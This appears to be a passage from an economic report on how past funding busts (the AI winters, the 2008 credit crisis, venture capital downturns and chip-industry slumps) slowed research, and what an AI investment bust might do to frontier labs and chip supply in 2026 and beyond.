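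Strategic Computing ended quietly. Haigh, drawing on Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), writes that DARPA's leaders stopped talking about it and moved the money to supercomputing for large numerical problems. General budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed. Speech recognition had gone well, and some of Carnegie Mellon's self-driving research became a foundation for later vehicles.

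Japan's government planned the Fifth Generation project to last ten years from 1982 and funded it steadily for most of the decade. The project still ended in the early 1990s without producing the machines its planners had described.

### What research lost and what continued

Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply to its lowest point in about 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Some of the people who stopped attending had come to sell products or find jobs, as the main American conference had begun to feel like a trade show by 1984. Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which made it harder for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to stay in the field. Their departure is probably the largest loss and is the hardest to measure, because nobody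 can count the AI papers they would have written.

Other measures of output rose. American patents in AI, expert systems and neural networks increased from fewer than 20 in 1988 to more than 120 in 1996, though changes in the rules on patenting algorithms explain part of the rise. But no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. Judea Pearl won it in 2011, largely for work on reasoning with probabilities that he had published in 1988, as the winter was beginning.

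Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, had a different history from the rest of the field. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could recognise only a limited range of patterns, and most AI researchers lost interest. Funding for neural networks was still scarce in the early 1980s, when expert systems were attracting plenty. A widely used AI textbook of 1983 dismissed the approach in two sentences. The revival began in 1986, at the height of the expert systems boom, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a practical way to train networks with several layers.

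Researchers developed neural networks through the second winter, mostly outside the leading AI departments. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and others worked in engineering schools or called their subject machine learning. Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 a commercial machine was using them to read cheques. The telecom crash later cut the budgets of the company laboratories that had protected this work.

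Haigh thinks AI became more interesting once people stopped caring about it, because researchers who had lost faith in hand-written rules were open to other methods. Neural networks and probabilistic methods did gain ground in those years. But Pearl's networks and the revival of neural networks both predate the bust, so the winter may have helped these methods spread but did not create them.

### Did the cuts slow the field?

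In most of these cases, disappointing results came before the loss of funding. American support for machine translation largely ended after a government panel reported in 1966 that it was not working. DARPA ended its speech programme after the demonstrations, and companies abandoned expert systems after trying to maintain them. In 1984, while investment was growing rapidly, the Yale researcher Drew McDermott warned a conference that inflated expectations would "eventually result in disaster". He described a scenario, much of which later happened, in which Strategic Computing collapsed, the startups failed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the term AI.

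Lighthill's objection was also sound. Theorists later showed that many standard AI problems belong to a class for which no known method avoids explosive growth in computing time. More money in 1975 would have bought faster computers, which help very little with such problems.

The best evidence for the opposite view comes from cuts that had little to do with results, such as the Mansfield Amendment and, partly, the quarrel at Edinburgh. The amendment pushed researchers towards military applications without greatly reducing the money at the main centres. Edinburgh lost people and momentum, and British AI did not recover until the 1980s, but by then researchers elsewhere had advanced the field. The cuts hurt Britain and robotics, but there is little sign that they delayed AI as a whole.

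Better-funded projects did not advance much further either. From the mid-1980s until 1994, including the start of the winter, an industrial consortium supported Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge as rules. Cyc did not become the general reasoning system its founder had imagined. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but growth in a country new to the field is weak evidence of what larger grants would have achieved at MIT.

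The winters themselves probably delayed AI only modestly. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network called AlexNet. Their win began the current boom. They combined training methods descended from the work of 1986 with a large collection of labelled images and cheap graphics chips. Better-funded researchers might have found some of the methods sooner, but they could not have used them at that scale in 1995, because the data and the chips did not exist.

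### How today's funding differs

Government agencies paid for most AI research during both winters, and a few officials could redirect the field. DARPA supplied about two-thirds of American federal money for AI in 1988. Today technology companies, lenders and private investors provide most of the money, and governments play a smaller role. No single manager can end a research programme across the industry, but investors all watch the same earnings reports, so they may withdraw their money at the same time.

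The sums are also far larger now. The five hyperscalers' capital spending in 2025, at more than $400 billion, was about 1,500 times the federal AI total for 1988, before adjusting for inflation. AI research survived the winters because it needed little money. A professor could carry on with a few students, and IBM's speech group could leave a mainframe running overnight. A lab that needs several times more compute for each generation of models cannot shrink to that scale and stay at the frontier.

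Revenue protects today's labs, unlike the researchers of 1974, who had almost nothing to sell. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion in early 2026 was more than 100 times the size of the North American expert systems market in 1997. As long as customers keep paying, a lab has income that does not depend on investors' mood. But the companies that sold expert systems also had customers, and lost them once the cost of upkeep became clear.

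Hardware may be the most important difference between the AI winters and a bust today. During the winters, computers kept getting faster because banks, offices and, later, video game players bought them. AI researchers benefited from that progress without paying for much of it, so Hinton's students could train AlexNet on graphics chips. AI companies are now among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so an AI bust would also take away some of the money for developing better ones.

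## The 2008 credit crisis and company research spending

In the AI winters, sponsors usually withdrew after research had disappointed them, so it is hard to tell how much damage the loss of money did by itself. That effect is easier to isolate in the 2008 credit crisis, when banks lost heavily on securities backed by American mortgages and then lent less to many borrowers, including companies whose laboratories were doing well. Economists have studied whether companies cut research when money is short, using that crisis, the Great Depression and several milder recessions. Most companies do, but how much they cut depends largely on how they fund it.

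### Why a recession should be a cheap time for research

In theory, companies should do more research in a recession. Barlevy (2005) traces this idea to the economist Joseph Schumpeter in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Research takes people away from making and selling things, and a company gives up less by moving them when sales are weak. Suppose an engineer running a production line adds $200,000 a year to profits in a boom but only $50,000 in a slump. Moving the engineer to the laboratory costs the company $150,000 a year less in the slump, and the ideas should be just as good. The same amount of research does seem to produce about as many patents in recessions as at other times.

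Companies partly follow this logic. They tend to retrain workers, reorganise and install newer machines when business is slack. But their research is procyclical, rising in good times and falling in bad ones. Barlevy studied American company research from 1954 to 2002 and found that growth in spending, in the number of scientists and engineers, or in both fell in almost every recession.

A shortage of credit doesn't seem to fully explain why growth in company research spending falls in recessions, even though profits fall just as banks become reluctant to lend. Barlevy looked at publicly traded firms with at least $50 million in cash, and at firms with a net worth of at least $150 million, which they could borrow against. If credit were the whole problem, these firms should have kept up their research or increased it, but growth in their research spending fell even more sharply in recessions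 than it did at other firms. Large firms also do most company research, so much of the overall decline must have come from companies that could have afforded to continue.

Barlevy's own explanation, set out in full in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007), is that innovators profit from a new idea only until rivals learn from it and improve on it, so they want to launch it while customers are spending freely. They could do the research in a slump and keep the result secret until the boom, but in practice companies patent their discoveries early. Fabrizio and Tsolmon later found that research rises and falls more with the economy in industries where products go out of date quickly and patents offer little protection.

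A frontier AI lab's best model often leads for only a few months, and competitors soon adopt the techniques behind it. Even a lab with plenty of cash might therefore postpone some research if customers stopped buying. But a lab would care much less about next year's sales if it expected enormous profits to go to the first company to build far more capable AI. The firms Barlevy studied were mostly improving ordinary products, so they had less reason to think this way.

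### How far research fell after 2008

Total American research and development spending by companies, universities and government rose from $377 billion in 2007 to $403 billion in 2008. It then slipped to about $400 billion in 2009, a fall of 1.7% after inflation, according to *Chapter 4. R&D*, part of a statistical report from the National Science Foundation. Credit markets were in turmoil by the last quarter of 2008, but the crisis hardly affected research that year, so budgets fell only after a lag.

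Companies were responsible for most of the decline. Their research spending fell by 2.9% in 2009, while federal spending rose by 3.3%, according to SSTI, an American non-profit that promotes technology-based growth. The government's economic stimulus included $7.7 billion for research that year.

The 2.9% fall was small for the worst recession since the 1930s, but total research spending had fallen in current dollars only once since the early 1950s. That was in 2002, after the technology crash, when it fell by less than 1% before recovering to about $290 billion in 2003.

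Research spending was slow to recover after 2009. SSTI reported growth of 0.7% in 2010 and 1.8% in 2011, when the economy grew by 4.2% and 3.9%. If the total had grown by 5% a year from 2008, slower than in the year before the crisis, it would have passed $460 billion in 2011. It reached $414 billion, at least 10% less. Companies avoided deep cuts but did not make up the lost growth.

### The firms that could not borrow

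National totals combine companies that had plenty of cash with companies that depended on their banks. *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2012) separated the two groups among 13,000 French firms between 1994 and 2004. Firms with good access to credit did relatively more research in bad times, as Schumpeter's theory predicts. Firms with poor access cut their research steeply in recessions and did not raise it by as much in recoveries, so a firm that went through several cycles would end up doing less research than one with steady sales.

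The French researchers found this pattern only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or have few physical assets. A company can offer a lender its factory as security, but a half-finished research project is worth little to a bank.

Barlevy found that firms with easy access to money cut research growth in recessions, while a French study by Aghion and colleagues found that such firms did relatively more research. Part of the difference may come from the measure. Barlevy measured growth in research spending, and Aghion and colleagues measured research as a share of a firm's total investment. If a firm stopped increasing its research budget and cut its other investment, its research growth would fall but research's share of investment would rise.

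The French study also leaves it unclear whether poor credit caused firms to cut research. It used missed payments to suppliers as its sign of poor credit. A firm that misses payments may be badly run or losing customers, and either could also explain the research cuts.

Huber (2018), in *Disentangling the Effects of a Banking Crisis*, avoided this problem by studying firms whose bank got into trouble for reasons unrelated to them. Commerzbank, which provided about 9% of bank lending to German companies and households, lost heavily on American mortgage securities and on the failures of Lehman Brothers and the big Icelandic banks. Germany had no housing crash, and Commerzbank's income from its German loans was still growing. But the bank's equity capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, fell by 68% between 2007 and 2009. Regulators require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital against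 their loans, so Commerzbank had to lend less.

Huber compared Commerzbank's customers with similar firms in the same county that used other banks. Commerzbank's customers reported tight credit in 2009 and 2010, but not before or after. Firms that relied entirely on Commerzbank employed 5.3% fewer people on average than firms that did not use it.

The effect on innovation was much larger. Among firms with a history of patenting, patent growth between 2005–2008 and 2009–2012 was about 55 percentage points lower at those that relied entirely on Commerzbank. Huber measures growth as the change divided by the average of the two periods, so if a comparable firm with another bank had 100 patents in each period, the Commerzbank customer would have gone from 100 to about 57. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from under 10 points to around 100.

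A patent takes about two years to produce, and the whole effect on patents came late in the period, after Commerzbank's customers had stopped reporting trouble with credit. Patent counts in 2010 would not yet have shown the credit crunch's harm to research.

Once credit returned to normal, the affected firms grew as fast as others but did not catch up in the next two years. Firms that had lost export sales in the same recession recovered fully in under two years. Losing a lender therefore seems to have done more lasting damage than losing customers, and Huber thinks the lost innovation may be the reason.

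Innovative firms that had never borrowed from Commerzbank also cut jobs if many other firms in their county had borrowed from it, especially where research-intensive companies were clustered. Huber attributes this to such firms learning from their neighbours and drawing on the same skilled workers. AI research is at least as concentrated, with several of the leading labs in and around San Francisco.

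Evidence from other banking crises is consistent with this. A study by Hardy and Sever of the Bank for International Settlements, summarised by the Washington think tank ITIF (2020), found that in the four years after a banking crisis, patenting fell 9.3% more in industries that depended heavily on outside finance than in industries that did not. Other kinds of economic crisis did not produce this gap.

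### Inventors and laboratories in the Great Depression

Thousands of American banks failed in the early 1930s. In *Crisis Innovation*, Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti found that independent inventors patented less where local banks were in trouble, but company patenting did not fall. Some of the inventors went to work for companies, which in the long run produced patents with greater impact. Inventors did not immediately leave the worst-hit areas in large numbers. An AI bust might likewise send researchers from failed startups to Google or Microsoft, where they would have far more compute.

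Nanda and Nicholas (2014) studied company laboratories in the same years and found that bank distress reduced the number and quality of patents, mainly at firms in capital-intensive industries, which need a lot of expensive plant and equipment. The overall damage was modest because many research firms were in places with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital. This may also be why the other study found no fall in company patenting as a whole. AI has become one of the most capital-intensive industries in the world, so it would have little of the protection that low capital needs gave some of those firms.

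### Venture capital in downturns

Startups seldom borrow from banks, because they lack steady income and have little to offer as security. Instead, venture capital funds buy shares in them, using money from pension funds, university endowments and other large investors. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) matched venture deals to 2.68 million American patents to see what happens to this money in recessions.

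In recessions, the number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% and the money invested in them by 39%, while the number of late-stage deals hardly changed. Within weeks of Covid's arrival in March 2020, early-stage deals were 34% below their level of the previous five months, but late-stage deals held up much better.

The quality of venture-backed innovation fell too. In normal times, patents from venture-backed firms were about 2.5 times as likely as others to be among the most cited 1%. In recessions they were only twice as likely. Howell and colleagues found that the decline came from a change in which young firms were patenting, with no sign that individual firms' patents got worse. The most likely reason is that investors backed safer firms. A later version of the paper, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, traces the effect to early-stage investments in startup hubs, where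 investors turned to less innovative firms that were closer to making a profit.

Fewer good ideas in a recession could also explain this, but the evidence favours a shortage of money. Startups that had raised funds in the six months before a recession did not suffer the same decline in quality. Venture investment fell about as much in biotechnology, where recessions barely affect customers, as in consumer goods. Venture funds also put a larger share of their deals into companies they had already invested in, since nobody else would rescue those companies. After the dot-com crash, funds with heavy losses in information technology became more likely to abandon their biotechnology companies.

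Losing the startups that only a boom would fund may matter even if many of them are bad, because booms seem to fund riskier experiments as well as some mistakes. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed 12,285 American startups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2004. Moving from a fairly quiet quarter for venture investment to a fairly busy one raised the chance of bankruptcy from 20% to 35%. But among the startups that reached the stock market, those from busy quarters were worth about $54 million more when they got there, and they had more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

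Booms might happen because exciting technologies attract money. To check, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much money had recently gone into buyout funds, which buy established companies. Large investors often put money into buyout and venture funds together, so a good period for buyouts gives venture funds more to spend for reasons unrelated to new technology. This extra money still led to riskier startups, but only experienced investors got noticeably bigger successes from it.

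Cautious investors can miss companies like Google. The venture firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google in early 1999, near the height of the internet boom, when Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated search. Its stake was worth $4 billion in 2005. A partner at another firm, Bessemer, had declined to meet Google's founders, who were working in a friend's garage. In a bust, more investors would act like Bessemer, and they would turn away the AI companies with the least conventional ideas.

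Some of the jobs a boom creates would not last even without a bust. Bai (2025), in *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market*, found that a sudden increase in local venture money led startups to hire more people, but the jobs were shorter-lived. Workers who took them were more likely to leave venture-backed companies altogether within two years, and those in science and engineering rose more slowly in seniority over the following two to five years. If a bust shrank AI startups, the field would therefore lose fewer careers than jobs.

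The largest independent labs are late-stage companies, which should help them in a downturn. But they need tens of billions of dollars, and the number of late-stage deals is little guide to whether investors can supply that much. The money going into late-stage deals did fall in Howell and colleagues' data, though too erratically for them to be confident that recessions were the cause. Hardly any company in the data had ever needed that much money.

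### Research that runs on compute

Most of this evidence concerns laboratories whose main cost is salaries. Barlevy discussed why that matters in *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models* (2004). A recession makes research less costly only if the research uses people who would otherwise be making things. Research that mainly uses goods the company has to buy should rise and fall with the economy, even in theory. Economists had set that possibility aside because most research spending goes on people. Frontier AI is an exception, because its largest cost is compute. A manufacturer can move an idle engineer into its laboratory without spending more money, but an AI lab needs more cash to rent more chips.

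Chips that a lab has already paid for are more like the idle engineer, because they can move to research when demand falls. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, with 60,000 serving customers and 40,000 doing research. If use of its products falls by a quarter, 15,000 chips become free, and the lab could increase its research compute by more than a third. But its income has fallen too, so it may be unable to keep paying for all 100,000. In a credit crunch with strong demand, customers would still be paying for the 60,000 chips that serve them, and the 40,000 doing research would be the easiest to give up.

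Companies are reluctant to dismiss researchers, who take their knowledge with them. That is probably one reason research spending fell by only 2.9% in 2009, when American companies cut their investment in buildings and equipment by well over a tenth. The firms in Huber's study also cut capital more than staff. Those that relied entirely on Commerzbank had 5.3% fewer workers and 14.8% less capital per worker, so their stock of buildings and machines was almost a fifth smaller. Even Google, which had plenty of cash, cut its capital spending by about two-thirds in 2009 while holding its research budget steady.

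An AI lab's research budget goes mostly to equipment, whether the lab buys its chips or rents them. For example, a lab that spends $10 billion a year on research, with $8 billion for compute and $2 billion for people, would have to cut compute spending by 25% to save 20% of its budget while keeping its staff. Results from ordinary laboratories therefore probably understate how much an AI lab short of money would cut its research budget.

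Cheaper chips could make up for some of this. If chip rents also fell by 25%, the lab could keep all its researchers and use as much compute as before on its smaller budget. But it would keep paying boom prices for any compute under long contracts unless it could renegotiate.

Compute should also be easier to rebuild than a research team. A company that closes a laboratory loses people who may never work together again, which helps explain why research at the French firms did not fully recover. A lab that gives up 10,000 chips can rent 10,000 others when funding returns, if enough are available. If data centre builders had stopped ordering chips in the meantime, the lab would have to wait for them to resume.

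Independent labs look much more like the French firms with poor credit than like Barlevy's cash-rich firms. They depend on outside money, and because they rent most of their compute, they own little that a lender could seize. The hyperscalers have long been more like Barlevy's firms, though less so now that their capital spending is overtaking their operating cash flow.

Small cuts would also matter more in AI than in other research. A company that kept its research budget flat in 2009 was doing about as well as its competitors, but an AI lab that had planned to triple its compute every year would fall far behind that plan on a flat budget. Even if chips kept getting cheaper at their usual rate, after two years it could afford about 1.7 times its starting compute instead of nine times.

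## Busts in the chip industry

A lab that gives up chips in a bust can rent others later only if chipmakers have kept making them, but chipmakers go through busts too. Their sales fell in 2001, 2009, 2019 and 2023, and spending on chipmaking equipment fell each time.

AI needs two main kinds of chip, processors and memory. Foundries, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make the processors that companies such as Nvidia design. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the DRAM, the memory that holds the data a processor is working on. Foundries and memory makers both buy equipment from toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits.

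### Why chipmaking swings

Factories take so long to build that chipmakers have to guess demand years ahead. SK Hynix opened its M15X factory after two years of construction, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix*, and expected full-scale production only in the following year. Companies also tend to make similar guesses. If four memory makers see the same shortage and each builds enough capacity to fill it, two years later they will have four times as much new capacity as needed.

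A similar expansion came before the 2019 slump. Design & Reuse's *Memory Forecast to Account for 43% of Total 2019 Semi Spending* (2019) reported that capital spending on memory rose from $14.7 billion in 2013 to $52 billion in 2018, as Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and several makers of flash storage added capacity.

A pause in demand is then enough to cause a bust. Customers build up stocks when chips are scarce and run them down when the shortage ends. A cloud company that uses 100 memory chips a month and has 300 in stock can halve its orders for six months without using any fewer. In late 2018, hyperscalers suddenly bought less memory, which exposed how much stock other buyers held, according to Gartner figures carried by EMSNow. The crashes of 1985 and 2001 began in much the same way, the first when the home computer boom ended and the second when PC sales slowed. Accountancy Age's *DRam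 makers face worst year since 1985* (2001) attributes both to weak demand and growing stocks.

Memory prices collapse because one company's DRAM is much like another's, and because most of the cost of making it is a factory the company has already paid for. A company has reason to keep its factory running as long as the price covers materials, power and wages. DRAM prices fell by 80% in the first half of 2001, and most makers were selling at a loss, according to The Register's *2001 worst DRAM year in history of world ever* (2001). In 2019 the industry shipped slightly more memory than the year before, but its revenue from memory fell by a third.

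### Four downturns

| Downturn | All chip sales | Memory sales | Chipmaking equipment sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −32% | −56% (DRAM, forecast) | −41% |
| 2009 | −9% | −20% (in 2008) | −46% |
| 2019 | −12% | −33% | −7% |
| 2023 | −8% | about −30% (forecast) | −1% |

Chip sales fell most in the 2001 crash. In October of that year, the industry's statistics body expected revenue of $139 billion, down from a record $204 billion, The Register (2001) reported. Equipment sales dropped from $47.7 billion to $28.1 billion, according to Semiconductor Digest (2002). Sales fell less in the financial crisis, to $226.3 billion in 2009, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Chip Sales Decline In 2009* (2010). But equipment sales fell to $15.9 billion, little more than half the 2008 figure, according to Circuits Assembly. Memory sales had already fallen by a fifth in 2008,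 according to WSTS (2009).

Equipment sales can fall much further than chip sales because chipmakers buy most of their tools to expand. Suppose a company with 100 machines adds ten a year and replaces five. If demand for its chips stops growing for a year, it needs only the five replacements, so its equipment orders fall by two-thirds even though its customers are buying as many chips as before. AI makes toolmakers especially vulnerable because AI demand for chips has been growing so fast.

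The two most recent downturns mostly hit memory chips. In 2019, sales of all other chips fell by only 1.7%, according to Design & Reuse. Equipment purchases that year fell by 44% in South Korea but rose by 68% in Taiwan, where TSMC is by far the largest buyer (SEMI, the toolmakers' trade association, 2020). In 2023, chip sales fell by 8.2% to $526.8 billion (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2024), and Vaux (TechInsights, 2023) expected memory sales to fall by about 30%. Equipment sales hardly changed, but only because Chinese companies, some of them using state money, bought 29% more. The figures in SEMI (2024) imply that sales outside China fell by about 12%.

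An AI bust would leave less investment in one part of the chip industry to offset cuts in another. TSMC could keep building in 2019 because the buyers of its processors had not cut back when memory buyers did. By 2026, processor and memory makers were both expanding to supply the same customers, the companies that build AI data centres.

The chip industry's capital spending has usually rebounded strongly after a bust. EMSNow's *Semiconductor Industry Capex Forecast to Slump in 2019 and 2020* (2019) counts six periods since 1983 in which it fell by a tenth or more. Most lasted two years, and spending surged by at least 45% two years after every fall up to 2010. The quickest recovery followed the financial crisis. Equipment sales rose by 148% to $39.5 billion in 2010, according to SEMI (2011). Chipmakers bought about $55 billion of equipment over 2009 and 2010, compared with the $59 billion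 they would have bought at the 2008 rate, so most of the equipment they went without in 2009 arrived about a year late.

### Did the chips stop improving?

Chipmakers measure progress in manufacturing generations, labelled in nanometres. Each generation packs more transistors, the switches that do the computing, into the same area than the last. If busts slowed the technology, new generations should have taken longer to arrive after a downturn.

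Intel led the industry during the first two downturns, and its schedule barely changed. It launched its 130-nanometre generation in 2001, while industry sales were falling by a third. Its 65-, 45-, 32- and 22-nanometre chips went on sale in January 2006, November 2007, January 2010 and April 2012. The 26-month gap spanning the financial crisis was four months longer than the gap before it and one month shorter than the gap after it. In February 2009, when many companies could hardly borrow, Intel announced it would spend $7 billion on American factories for the 32-nanometre generation.

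TSMC had taken the lead by 2019. It began mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018 and at 5 nanometres in 2020, so the memory slump fell between two generations only two years apart. The next two generations took longer, with 3 nanometres at the end of 2022 and 2 nanometres in late 2025. The 2023 downturn came between those two, but TSMC had already named 2025 as its target for 2 nanometres in 2022, before the slump took hold.

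The longest delay of the period happened in good years. Intel planned its 10-nanometre generation for about 2016 but did not sell the chips in quantity until 2019, because too many came out defective. Its revenue reached new records during the delay.

A bust does little to delay new generations of chips because they are among the best investments a struggling chipmaker can make. Smaller transistors let a chipmaker get more chips from each disc of silicon, or wafer, which lowers the cost of each chip when prices are falling. In 2009, Gartner forecast that the industry's capital spending would fall by nearly half, to $22.9 billion, and that most of the remaining equipment purchases would go towards new generations of memory (*Worldwide semiconductor industry capital spending will decline by 47.9 percent* (2010)). The first factory for a new generation also needs far fewer machines than a worldwide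 expansion.

Projects that pay off only at high volume have done worse. A 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of today's 300-millimetre wafers and should make each chip cheaper. In May 2008, Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced that they were aiming for a pilot line by 2012. Toolmakers would have had to redesign almost every factory machine for a handful of customers whose orders had just collapsed. The date slipped, and ASML paused its work in 2013 during another dip in industry spending. No chipmaker has used the larger wafers in production.

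The financial crisis probably wasn't the main reason chipmakers haven't moved to wafers larger than 300 millimetres. Few companies were big enough to fill factories for larger wafers, and toolmakers remembered how long they had taken to earn back what they spent on the move from 200 to 300 millimetres. Chipmakers opened their first large 300-millimetre factories around the time of the 2001 crash and kept adding more in the following years, which suggests that a slump alone doesn't make them abandon a project they really want.

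### Who led after each bust

Downturns changed which companies led the chip industry more than they changed its technology. In December 2001 Toshiba said it would stop making ordinary DRAM and sell its American plant to Micron (Design & Reuse, *2002 will bring more chip consolidation after worst year ever, says Dataquest*, 2001). Samsung kept investing, and a year later Vision Systems Design ranked it second to Intel in chip sales.

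The next two failures removed whole companies. Qimonda, the former memory division of the German chipmaker Infineon, filed for insolvency in January 2009. Elpida, the last big Japanese DRAM maker, survived the financial crisis with government help but went bankrupt in February 2012, and Micron bought it the following year. Three companies have made most of the world's DRAM ever since. They can limit new capacity more easily than a dozen rivals could, but if one makes a bad decision, customers have only two other large suppliers.

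TSMC rose partly because it invested during a bust. Its founder, Morris Chang, returned as chief executive in June 2009 and raised capital spending from $1.9 billion in 2008 to $2.7 billion in 2009 and $5.9 billion in 2010. Equipment purchases in Taiwan fell by only 13% in 2009, compared with 40% in North America. Investors worried that TSMC was overbuilding, but smartphones then created huge demand for advanced processors, and TSMC had the factories to meet it. The same decision would look reckless if smartphones had sold poorly, so TSMC's success doesn't show that building through a slump is generally wise.

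High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shows how a choice made in one slump can affect AI years later. HBM is DRAM stacked in layers and placed beside a processor so that data moves between them much faster. Nearly every advanced AI chip needs it. SK Hynix made the first version with the American chip designer AMD in 2013, but hardly anyone bought it for years. Samsung reportedly cut back its HBM team during the memory slump in 2019, while SK Hynix kept developing the technology. When demand for AI chips surged in 2023, SK Hynix was Nvidia's main HBM supplier.

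In 2023 SK Hynix was losing money and cut its total investment by more than half, but it spared HBM. Samsung kept its investment roughly level and still fell behind, so total spending that year did not decide which company led in HBM. If the reports about Samsung are right, the 2019 slump left AI companies with one strong HBM supplier when they could have had two. Shortages of HBM limited how many AI chips companies could make. The slump is about the clearest case of a chip bust slowing AI, though it is impossible to say by how many months.

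Samsung has since caught up, overtaking SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein cited in 권 and 박 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*.

### The Korean sell-off of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the valuations of companies that make memory chips for AI fell. South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, in which Samsung and SK Hynix weigh heavily, fell by 10% on 23 June. Jun (2026), in *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%*, attributed the fall to foreign investors taking profits. Further one-day drops of 5% to 11% followed through July. By 29 July the index had closed at 5,663 (Lee 2026, *Seoul stocks plunge for 2nd day amid growing panic sell-off*), 38% below its level before the first fall.

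Profit-taking could explain the selling in June, but not five weeks of it. On 2 July investors were worried about weaker demand for AI chips. Two weeks later they were worried about slower spending on AI data centres and more competition in memory (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI tumbles back below 7,000 in 'Black Thursday' rout*). Associated Press' *South Korea's Kospi index sinks more than 10% on heavy selling* (2026) also reported fears that Chinese AI startups and chipmakers would reduce established companies' profits. The KOSPI fell by 5% on 7 July, even though Samsung reported record earnings that day.

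The companies did not cut their investment. By early August SK Hynix had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to just under 50 trillion won, or roughly $36 billion (S&P Global, 2026). In October it announced that spending would rise significantly again in 2027. Its third-quarter operating profit was 83 trillion won on sales of 105 trillion (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*), so two months' profit could pay for a year's investment.

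TSMC held its 2026 budget at a record $60 billion to $64 billion and raised its forecast for the year's sales growth to 44%. It also announced another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan, which should start production in the first half of 2028, and brought forward the opening of its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). In October it said even this would not meet demand, and it was considering a further expansion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

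The only clear harm was that SK Hynix stopped considering a stock market listing for Solidigm, its American flash storage business. It cited volatile markets and the fall in chip shares. A company that needed to sell shares to build its next factory would have had to delay the factory.

Chipmakers with huge profits can therefore ignore their share prices while customers keep ordering, but this is much weaker evidence of what they would do if orders stopped. SK Hynix describes its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out until 2029, but that includes deals still under negotiation. Signed agreements with 14 customers cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. These agreements usually run for five years, fix a price range and require deposits (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Those terms would discourage customers from cancelling. However, the customers include the big cloud companies,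 which an AI bust would hit at the same time, and a supplier can seldom force its largest buyers to take chips they cannot use.

SK Hynix also reported requests for more than twice the HBM it can supply. Buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need because they expect to receive only part of their order, so some of that demand could disappear as quickly as hyperscalers' demand did in 2018.

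SK Hynix can still slow its expansion if demand falls. It is building the shells of its new factories earlier than planned, but it plans to open the clean rooms, the dust-free halls where production happens, in stages and to install equipment only as demand requires. Equipment costs much more than the building, so in a bust the company could avoid most of the spending and still have a finished shell for the recovery.

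A rule that SK Hynix has followed would also limit the cut in spending. The company aims to keep capital spending at about 35% of sales, averaged over three years, according to TrendForce (2025). If sales halved after two steady years, average sales would fall by only a sixth. But SK Hynix cut its investment by more than half in 2023, so the rule does not hold when the company is losing money.

### From factory orders to AI labs

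When chipmakers cut their orders for equipment, the supply of chips hardly changes that year. Existing factories keep running, and toolmakers still deliver the tools they have already started building. Epoch AI estimates that even a major upgrade of an existing factory takes about two years, counting delivery, installation and the time needed to reach a good yield.

Suppose the world's factories can make 100 units of AI chips in 2027, their owners plan to expand output by 30% a year, and a new machine takes two years from order to useful output. If a bust leads the owners to order no machines in 2027 or 2028, output can still reach 130 units in 2028, because they ordered the machines for that expansion in 2026. Output then stays at 130 in 2029 and 2030, instead of the planned 169 and 220. The shortfall in 2030, three years after orders stopped, is 41%.

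During a bust, factories built for the boom would have spare capacity and memory would be cheap, so a lab with money could buy more compute per dollar than before. But chipmakers would also cut spending, which would make chips scarce when demand recovered. According to InternetNews' *Chipping Away at Recovery?*, Gartner's analysts predicted in 2001 that the year's spending cuts would make chips scarce in 2003.

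Chipmakers' caution could lengthen the shortage. After a downturn, most of them wait for four to six good quarters before raising their spending much, according to research summarised by Fudzilla (2019). If AI companies began buying heavily again in January 2029, a chipmaker that waited six quarters would order equipment in mid-2030 and sell the resulting chips in mid-2032. The 2010 rebound was much faster, and finished factory shells would shorten the wait. Foundries could also switch some capacity from phones and PCs to AI. But a lab whose investors returned in 2029 could still have money to spend before enough new chips were available.

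## Big technology companies' spending in past downturns and in 2026

Chipmakers could ignore falling share prices in the summer of 2026 because their largest customers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, kept ordering. All four have been through earlier downturns. In 2001, 2008–2009 and 2022–2023, most of the companies that cut their capital spending easily had the money to maintain it. The exception was Amazon, which was running out of money in 2001. By late 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were all spending more cash than their businesses generated, so a bust could force them to cut spending, which earlier downturns mostly did not.

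These figures come from the companies' own accounts. Microsoft's financial years end in June, and Meta's figures include some lease payments.

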